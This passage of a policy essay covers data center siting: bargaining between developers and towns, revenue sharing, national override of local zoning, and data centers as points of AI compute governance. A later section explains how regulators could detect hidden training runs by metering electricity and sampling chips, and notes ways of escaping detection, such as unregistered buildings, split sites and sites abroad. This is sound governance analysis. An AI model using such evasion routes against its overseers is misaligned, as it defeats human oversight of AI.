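The bargaining formula used earlier for delay and relocation, P = c + b(S − c), shows how deals that look fair can widen the gap between communities. Suppose a site is worth $100 million to the developer (S) and the project would do $40 million of harm (c) in either of two towns. One town has experienced lawyers and bargaining power (b) of 0.6, while the other has a part-time attorney and bargaining power of 0.1.

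| | Well-advised town | Poorly advised town |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $76 million | $46 million |
| Harm | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net gain | $36 million | $6 million |

Both towns agree freely and both gain, but the first gains six times as much. If the second town underestimates the harm at $20 million, its payment falls to $28 million and it loses $12 million without knowing it.

Refusals can make this worse, because when a town that can afford studies and a long zoning dispute turns a developer away, the developer may go to one that can't, as Mahoney describes in Colleton County. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues warn that smaller communities probably have less legal expertise and fewer planning staff, so the move to rural areas may bring developers to the places least able to negotiate. The benefits may be smaller there too. Athens Independent's *Why better-off cities and towns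 see more benefits from data centers* reports larger total gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years than in those with only one.

However, a lack of money does not seem to make communities accept whatever developers offer. Gadget Review's *Working-Class Neighborhoods Are Resisting Data Centers* describes research by Holtzman that found the strongest opposition in neighborhoods with median incomes below $72,000, and unusually little in the richest ones. Developers canceled 28.2% of the projects that met organized resistance and 5.2% of the others. Opposition may not have caused the whole difference, since residents may be more likely to fight projects that were already weak.

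Stopping a project and negotiating a good contract also take different skills. A few determined residents can fill a council meeting, but checking a noise model, a tax forecast and an assignment clause takes paid experts. In mining, permanent organizations such as the Northern Territory's land councils could both stop projects and negotiate good contracts. The evidence on data centers still consists mostly of individual cases.

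### Paying for negotiators

The cheapest remedy is for the developer to pay for the community's advisers. A $1 million budget for lawyers, engineers and an accountant would be about 0.014% of the cost of a $7 billion data center. De Beers paid for advisers to the communities near its Victor mine, so there is a precedent.

Groups that depend on the developer for money may be reluctant to challenge it, as at Atlantic Yards. A state could avoid this by funding host communities through a fee on every data center applicant and letting them choose their own advisers. A community should keep the money even if it refuses the data center, so that it isn't rewarded for signing.

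In Australia's Northern Territory, permanent land councils negotiated with mining companies for Aboriginal groups. For decades, the federal government paid an amount equal to the mining royalties from Aboriginal land into a fund. The land councils received 40% of this money, people in the affected areas 30%, and Aboriginal people across the Territory the other 30%. A group facing its first mining proposal could therefore rely on an organization that had negotiated many others. Rural counties could share a negotiating office in the same way, though an office that handled every project in a state might put a quick deal ahead of a particular town's objections.

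Advisers help little if the community has nothing to withhold. Even the best negotiators would not give Sturgeon Lake a veto, and the Memphis groups already had good lawyers.

### Setting minimum terms

A statutory minimum protects communities that cannot negotiate, including those outside the boundary. The case for one is strongest for air pollution. Qiang and colleagues calculate that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on new turbines would prevent damage worth 1.49 to 1.62 times its cost over 30 years. The benefits no longer exceed the costs if a state counts only the damage within its own borders, or only the short period that a temporary turbine spends at one site. Mississippi therefore has little financial reason to require SCR, even though the country would gain. A national standard that applied to each turbine wherever it moved would solve both problems.

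A minimum payment is harder to set, because a poor town that would accept less might lose the project to another state. Developers may also treat the minimum as the normal price and refuse to offer more. Limits on noise, pollution and water use carry less of this risk, because they reduce the harm instead of setting a minimum payment for it.

### Sharing revenue across a region

Sharing tax revenue across a region would reduce the gap between communities that remains after deals are made. In the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, a 1971 state law requires each municipality to put 40% of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base into a regional pool. Places with less taxable property per resident get more from the pool. If a data center added $1 billion to a suburb's tax base, about $400 million of that would go into the pool. Other towns would gain from the project, and the suburb would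 have less reason to offer a large tax abatement to win it.

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 requires each regional Native corporation to share 70% of its revenue from timber and minerals with the others, so a region without a valuable deposit still receives some of the income from the Red Dog zinc mine.

Sharing the money with neighboring communities could leave the host worse off, because the host bears the noise. If a data center brings a town $10 million a year and does $8 million of harm, giving up 40% of the money leaves the town $2 million worse off, so it would be sensible to refuse the project. The law could let the host keep enough to cover the harm and share only the surplus. At 40% of the remaining $2 million, the town would give up $800,000 and still come out $1.2 million ahead. Someone would have to estimate the harm, and the host would have a reason to exaggerate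 it, but an independent assessor could use the noise, water and air measurements that a good agreement already requires.

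## National override and the governance of AI compute

An American town can still refuse to rezone private land for a data center that the federal government wants. In England, a minister can approve one that the local council refused. Canada's cabinet can declare a project to be in the national interest and settle most of its federal approvals at once, but it must still consult Indigenous peoples.

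| Country | How the national government speeds up projects | Local power that survives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Faster federal permits, federal money, federal land | Zoning on private land |
| Canada | Advance approval under federal law for listed projects | Duty to consult, provincial powers, and municipal zoning unless the province overrides it |
| England | Ministers can overturn a refusal or take over the decision | The first decision in most cases, negotiated obligations, court challenges |

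National governments have another interest in large data centers, which are among the few places where a regulator could observe or limit what an AI company does. The rules for building them therefore also affect compute governance.

### Federal permits and federal land in the United States

The main federal measure is *Executive Order 14318*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. It directs agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review, publish schedules for their permits, and offer loans, grants and tax incentives.

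The order also limits when federal money triggers an environmental review. Agencies must presume that aid worth less than half of a project's cost gives the government no substantial control over it. A $3 billion loan toward a $7 billion data center would therefore not normally require a federal review, so neighbors would lose one source of information about the project.

But according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, the order leaves state permits, zoning laws and energy regulation in place, so a developer with every federal permit still needs the town to rezone the land.

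The federal government has more freedom on its own land. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* reports that the Paducah project will include 2 GW of gas power and more than $100 billion of private investment. It is expected to create 600 permanent jobs, or one for every $167 million invested. The department is also leasing land in southern Ohio to SB Energy for a 10 GW data center.

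According to NOTUS, federal sites let developers avoid local opposition and zoning disputes. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*. They note that recent Army leases, which can last 50 years, require developers to obey all applicable federal, state and local laws. They also warn that environmental reviews and lease negotiations could make development slower on federal land than on private land.

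Much depends on which local laws are "applicable". In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the US Supreme Court let California require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court found that a state could impose environmental conditions on such a project but assumed that it could not dictate how the land was used. A town near a federal site may therefore be unable to use zoning to block a data center there, though the state can still limit exhaust from the data center's turbines. The town may also control a water connection or a road outside the site.

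The town's share of the money is less certain. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* says that public land is exempt from state and local taxes and recommends that Congress require a payment equal to the full amount of those taxes. Many states do tax a private company's buildings or leases on federal land, but a town should check whether its state does before counting on any revenue.

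Public lands outside the Energy Department's sites are harder to use because the developer needs a right-of-way, which brings further environmental evaluation. NOTUS reports that residents and environmental groups are already challenging a plan for federal land in Nevada. Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill to ban AI data centers from all federal land.

### Could Congress override local zoning?

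In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a provision that might have done so. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI systems. The provision did not mention data centers, but its definition of an AI system included "hardware" and any "utility" that used AI. The Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* argues that the provision would have covered data centers. The National Conference of State Legislatures gave the same warning at the time.

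That reading is plausible for a ban on AI data centers. It is less plausible for a noise or height limit that applies to every industrial building, because the provision exempted laws that treated AI the same as other systems. The Senate removed the provision before the bill became law, so no court had to decide the question.

The White House has since moved away from overriding local land-use decisions. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress preempt burdensome state AI laws, but not state zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes. It also says states should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", so a state could decide whether a data center is built but not whether its operator may train a dangerous model there.

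The December 2025 executive order that led to this framework exempts data center laws from the preemption bill it calls for, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). But the order also directs agencies to find federal funds they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and that part has no such exemption. A state might therefore hesitate to restrict data centers even though it keeps the legal power to do so.

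Several bills were pending in late 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett's H.R. 10119 | Bar federal agencies from overriding state or local siting powers on non-federal land | In a House committee since August |
| Bresnahan's H.R. 9262 | Protect local zoning decisions and require a CBA before a developer gets federal tax incentives | Introduced in June |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium | Pause construction and upgrades of AI data centers nationwide | Introduced in March |
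| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Preempt state AI laws for three years | Released in June |

Republican Representative Tom Barrett's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also stop agencies from making a town give up its zoning power in return for federal data center funds. But it would leave federal land open and would not stop a later Congress from overriding towns. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. Barrett had voted for the 2025 provision, according to Center for American Progress Action.

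Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) reports that Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, wants to shield small towns from developers' lawsuits. Such protection would address the problem Saline Township faced when it settled a case it might have won. The Obernolte and Trahan draft, described in Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), concerns AI laws in general. As in 2025, whether such a law reached data centers would depend on how it defined AI.

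These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them.

Congress probably has the power to override local bans, but nobody has tested it. Legis1, summarizing a Congressional Research Service report of September 2026, explains that Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce, since courts have treated the internet as part of that commerce. No court has ruled on data centers specifically. The Constitution prevents Congress from ordering a town council to vote for a rezoning, so Congress would have to forbid certain local restrictions or create a federal permit that replaces local approval.

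Federal law already limits local control over other infrastructure, to different degrees. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lets towns decide where cell towers go but bars them from effectively prohibiting mobile service. A town must act within a reasonable time, give written reasons, and not refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards. A similar law for data centers would let a town move a campus away from houses but not ban it. Towns have less control over interstate gas pipelines, because a company with a federal certificate can take the land it needs if it pays for it. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that advises energy companies, also cites pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for overriding data center bans.

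An override seems unlikely soon. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, many Republicans campaigned on local control, and the White House's own framework protects zoning. In September, even a House-passed bill to protect households from data centers' energy costs stalled when one Democratic senator objected, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* reports.

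State governments are a more immediate threat to a town's veto than the national government is. West Virginia has barred its counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review.

### Canada's Building Canada Act

Canada's Parliament passed the Building Canada Act in June 2025. It allows the federal cabinet to list a project as being in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the law treats the federal approvals that the project needs as if officials had already decided in its favor. A minister then issues one document with the conditions for all of them.

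The government must consult Indigenous peoples whose rights the project may affect before listing it and again before setting its conditions. In an ordinary review, consultation can still lead officials to refuse a permit, but under the act the main decision comes at the start, when the community may know little about the project's effects. Traditional owners in Australia's Northern Territory also have to decide early, but they can say no.

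In July 2025, nine First Nations in Ontario asked a court to strike down parts of the act and a related Ontario law. They argued that governments cannot consult properly about a project after committing to it. The constitutional duty to consult still applies under the act, so a First Nation can also challenge the listing of a particular project. If the court found the consultation inadequate, it could cancel the approval, so a company that expects a challenge has reason to seek the nation's agreement first.

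The act matters more for mines than for data centers. The first five projects that Prime Minister Mark Carney referred to the new Major Projects Office, in September 2025, included two mines but no data center. The act speeds up federal approvals, and a data center on private land may need few of them. The cabinet also needs a province's written consent to list a project that falls within its exclusive powers, and municipal zoning is a provincial matter.

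Unlike the federal act, provincial law can override municipal rules. Ontario's Special Economic Zones Act of 2025 lets the provincial cabinet exempt chosen developers from provincial laws and municipal by-laws within a zone. In Alberta, a power plant approval from the province's utilities commission prevails over municipal land-use rules. A municipality that opposed a campus like Wonder Valley could not use zoning to stop a gas plant the commission had approved, though the data center buildings would still need local permission.

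### Refused applications in the United Kingdom

In England, the local council is the first to decide most data center applications. If it refuses, the developer can appeal to a planning inspector, and the housing secretary can take over the appeal and decide it. The secretary can also take over, or "call in," an application before the council decides.

Ministers have used these powers for data centers. Three Rivers District Council refused one on protected green belt land at Abbots Langley, north of London, and Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary, approved it in May 2025. Two months later she approved another at Iver, which Buckinghamshire Council had refused. The campaign groups Foxglove and Global Action Plan challenged the Iver decision in court because the government had not required an environmental impact assessment. In January 2026 the government conceded that the approval was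 legally flawed.

In AI Growth Zones, introduced in 2025, the UK government promises data center developers help with planning and faster access to power. The zones include sites at Culham in Oxfordshire, in north-east England, and in Wales and Scotland. Designation does not grant planning permission. In Wales and Scotland, planning powers belong to the devolved governments, so a minister in London cannot overturn a council's refusal there.

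Developers in England can also ask to use the process for nationally significant infrastructure, previously used for projects such as power stations and major roads. If the secretary of state agrees, the council no longer decides the application, but it can still submit a report on the local effects, which the secretary of state must consider.

An English council that expects to lose an appeal keeps some bargaining power. Developers commonly make binding promises, called section 106 obligations, to pay for roads or other local needs. The obligations must be necessary to make the project acceptable, directly related to it, and reasonable in scale, which is close to the American test for exactions. They can form part of an approval on appeal, so a council does not lose the payments by refusing the project. A native title group in Australia, by contrast, loses its chance of a royalty if it refuses.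 But an English council could not demand a general community fund like the one Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated.

### Why data centers are a point of control over AI

A government that wants to supervise advanced AI could try to regulate the data, the algorithms or the computing. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing is easier to govern because:

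- a large group of AI chips is detectable
- an owner can exclude people from using the chips
- a regulator can count the chips and measure their speed
- very few companies can make them

The site adds further evidence. A gigawatt campus covers hundreds of acres, needs permits and large power lines, and appears in satellite images. Its electricity use also limits how much computing can take place there. The total number of calculations, C, is:

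C = P × e × u × t

P is the power that reaches the computing equipment, e is the number of calculations per unit of energy, u is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the operator achieves, and t is the time in seconds. The table shows how long a site would take to perform 10²⁶ calculations if e is one trillion calculations per joule, roughly what recent AI chips can do, and u is 40%. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs at that level, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

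| Computing power | Time to perform 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|
| 10 MW | 289 days |
| 100 MW | 29 days |
| 824 MW (Abilene) | 3.5 days |

A regulator can therefore use an electricity meter to rule out a very large training run at a small site, but not to tell what a large site is doing. A campus that answers chatbot questions all month may use as much power as one that trains a new model. The regulator would also have to revise any threshold set in megawatts as chips improve, because if e doubles, each site needs half the time for the same training run.

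### What a regulator would need from a site

Reporting is the least intrusive requirement. The operator would tell the government how many chips it has, who owns them, which companies use them, and when someone starts a training run above a certain size. Trump's data center order already defines eligible projects by the megawatts they dedicate to AI training, inference and related work, so officials who apply that definition will have collected some of the information a register would need.

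Inspection would let the government check these reports. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would test whether the record matched snapshots from a random sample of chips.

The sample can be small. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a hidden run, and inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

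1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are used in the hidden run, sampling 300 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting it, even at a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. This works only if the snapshots are genuine and inspectors know about every chip, so an unregistered building would defeat it.

The ability to limit use is the hardest requirement to meet. A regulator could order the operator to stop a training run, cut off a customer or reduce the power to part of the campus. It would need legal authority and staff who could confirm that the operator had complied. Turning off the electricity would be a crude alternative, because it would also interrupt service to hospitals, banks and other customers unconnected to the run.

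The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would go much further. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would cap the size of training runs and place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. Local approval records would be most useful to inspectors for finding large campuses, since a cluster of 17 H100s would fit in a small room and need no rezoning.

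The government can impose these requirements more simply on federal land, because it is the landlord. Doran and colleagues note that federal leases commonly include inspection rights, though mainly to check that the tenant complies with the lease and protects the property. Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure went further, requiring developers on federal sites to help the government evaluate the risks of models developed there. Trump's July order revoked it. A later administration could put similar terms in new leases, but changing a signed 50-year lease would be much harder.

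AI Now wants every data center on federal land to report monthly to a federal agency. Its proposals focus more on public burdens, such as energy use, than on dangerous models, but the same agency could collect information on both.

### How local agreements help and hinder national control

Local agreements already produce information that a national regulator could use. St. Louis's terms require yearly electricity reports, and a Pennsylvania law passed in July 2026 requires data centers to report their energy and water use, according to Center for American Progress Action. Neither the St. Louis terms nor the Pennsylvania law was written for AI safety.

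A yearly total of electricity use can hide a training run that lasts a few days. Monthly peaks or hourly readings would be more useful, and the reports would have to include electricity from on-site gas plants. They should also name the companies using the chips. A town might accept a confidentiality clause that keeps hourly readings from the developer's competitors, but the clause should let regulators see them.

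Common reporting rules would help both towns and the federal government. If Congress set one standard, a town could check whether the operator had kept its promises on power. A federal agency could compare sites across the country without having to combine hundreds of incompatible reports from towns that each use a different form.

Tax revenue from a data center gives local officials a conflict of interest. Festus expects to collect $22 million a year in utility tax from its data center starting in 2031. If a national regulator later halved the data center's electricity use to limit AI training, and the tax fell in proportion, the city would lose $11 million a year. Its officials would have a reason to side with the operator against the regulator, even if they had never wanted to influence AI policy.

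Any charge per megawatt-hour gives a town a financial interest in keeping the chips busy. A larger fixed payment would reduce that interest and protect the town's budget. The national government could also compensate towns for revenue they lose because of a safety limit, which would cost little compared with the value of a large campus. A clause that freezes local rules is less of an obstacle to such a limit, because a town's contract cannot bind Congress.

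Local bodies also lack the authority and knowledge to judge the AI models that a data center trains or runs. A planning commission can measure a building's height and estimate its traffic, but it may not know who will use the site, and the user may change several times. If a council refused a special permit for fear that the chips would train a dangerous model, the developer could argue in court that the zoning ordinance does not cover models. Residents should therefore not take a town's approval as evidence that the AI work inside is safe.

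### Where refused computing goes

Suppose companies plan to build 50 GW of data centers and local governments refuse 10 GW. If 8 GW of the refused capacity moves elsewhere and opens a year late, the final total is 48 GW, or 4% less than planned. Counting all 10 GW as lost would greatly overstate the effect of local opposition on total capacity. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has good data on how much refused capacity moves.

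The Regulatory Review cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025. Like the 2026 counts, this estimate does not subtract projects that developers built elsewhere. Delay alone can still matter. If a government expected to pass an AI safety law within a year, postponing 8 GW until after the law passed could matter more than permanently preventing 2 GW.

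Projects that one community refuses may move to places with weaker protections. Within the United States, these could include a county with no zoning, a federal site, or a state like West Virginia. The environmental harm then falls on people with less power to refuse it, while national regulators keep the same authority over the chips.

Projects that move abroad are harder to supervise. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi. The project shows that companies can build at this scale outside the United States, although local refusals did not cause the decision to build there. The United Arab Emirates has no elected local councils like those that developers face in the United States.

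The United States would keep some control over such a site. American export rules require licences for advanced AI chips going to certain countries, and officials can require reporting or inspections as a condition of the licence. But the government cannot send inspectors into Abu Dhabi without the host country's cooperation, and once the chips have arrived, it has little leverage beyond withholding repairs and future shipments. That leverage will shrink further if Chinese chips become good enough to replace American ones.

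Refusals could also make domestic monitoring harder by breaking up large projects. Developers might respond to the size thresholds in New York's proposed moratorium and Pennsylvania's order by building several smaller sites, which are harder to find and inspect than a single gigawatt campus. Splitting projects this way would be easier for inference than for training.

### Moratoria as a way to slow AI

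Towns usually adopt moratoria to protect their land, water and electricity bills, but some national politicians want a pause because of AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Its pause would last until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

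The bill had little support at first. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee would soon vote on data center energy legislation without considering a moratorium. On November 17, two weeks after the midterm elections, representatives including Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree joined two newly elected members in calling for the bill's passage. McGovern said "the alarm bells are flashing" on AI, and Pingree emphasized energy costs and pollution. President Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

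The national bill is better designed to slow AI than a collection of local moratoria. It would apply in every state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving to another county. It would also cover upgrades, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Most local measures restrict new buildings, which leaves owners of existing data centers free to install faster chips. Neither kind of moratorium would stop construction abroad.

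The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a national pause and recommends that any federal rules leave state and local powers intact. A town could then keep refusing data centers after the national pause ended. The paper also cites three groups, including Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network, that have called for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands.

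In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), former senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, urge Congress to avoid a "misguided panic". They oppose outright bans because the United States could lose its AI race with China. Their argument is more convincing against a long national moratorium than against a few local ones, because most projects refused in one place can still go elsewhere in the country. For the same reason, local moratoria are less effective at slowing AI.

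A pause also does not make AI safer unless governments use the time. A town cannot pass a law on model testing, and blocking one data center does not regulate the models already running in others. Supporters of safety regulation could still gain from local opposition if companies decided that accepting national rules was the only way to regain public trust.

### Arguments for a local veto

The people who live beside a data center bear its noise and pollution, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Wisconsin Representative Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor in 2026, said on his campaign website, "No data center should be forced on a community that doesn't want it." A veto lets residents protect themselves without first proving to a distant official that their objections are serious enough.

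A veto also gives towns something to trade. The bargaining model and the Northern Territory's stronger mining agreements suggest that developers tend to pay more when they cannot build without consent. A town that would rather have the money than refuse can sell its consent, so a veto does not necessarily mean fewer data centers.

Critics reply that the veto often belongs to the wrong people. A council may accept a data center whose noise disturbs the next township, or refuse one that a poor neighborhood wants for its tax revenue. This is a good objection to giving every decision to the municipality that contains the site, but it doesn't show that a national official would represent the neighbors better.

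Local refusal can also expose mistakes that national officials miss. At Iver, the council refused a data center, but ministers approved it without requiring the environmental assessment they should have. Campaigners exposed the error through the courts. Councils make mistakes too, such as refusing closed-loop sites because of exaggerated fears about water use. Requiring both councils and ministers to publish their reasons and evidence would help correct such errors.

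### Arguments against a local veto

National security is the argument federal officials use most. West Virginia's legislature cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks when it restricted local control. Scott Segal of Bracewell expects the country to build data centers whatever towns decide, because "it's too important". President Trump mainly makes an economic case, saying in ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026) that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

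The security argument is about the country's total computing capacity, so it rarely justifies requiring a particular town to host a campus. If a developer has five suitable sites, the country loses little when one town refuses. The argument is stronger if nearly every town refuses, or if a military project needs a particular location. A government could reserve its override for those cases and require a public finding that no other site would do.

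The holdout problem arises when one party can block something that many others need. Suppose a transmission line must cross 20 towns, each with a veto and each with a 95% chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 agree is only 36%. The last town could also demand a very large payment, because its refusal would waste the work already done on the other 19.

A data center campus needs the consent of far fewer towns than a pipeline or long-distance power line does, and its developer can often choose another site. Pipelines and power lines are therefore better precedents for overriding local control of the lines that feed a data center than of the campus itself. A town with unusually good grid access could still ask for too much, but the developer can refuse to pay more than the site is worth to it. Any payment beyond the harm to the town is a transfer to the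 town rather than a loss to the country.

The argument from shared benefits is that AI may help people everywhere, while a town counts only its own costs. Suppose a project would bring the rest of the country $500 million in benefits and do $40 million of harm to its neighbors. The neighbors would have no reason to accept the project without compensation, but a $60 million payment would leave them $20 million better off and the rest of the country $440 million ahead. If the developer's share of the benefits is too small to cover that payment, the national government could contribute.

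Some residents will refuse any payment, as the 12 village councils in Orissa did. Respecting their decision sometimes means the country gives up a valuable project, but overriding it places the full burden of the national interest on people who never agreed to bear it. The shared-benefits argument also depends on the AI in the data center being good for the country, which neither a town council nor a minister deciding a planning appeal can reliably determine.
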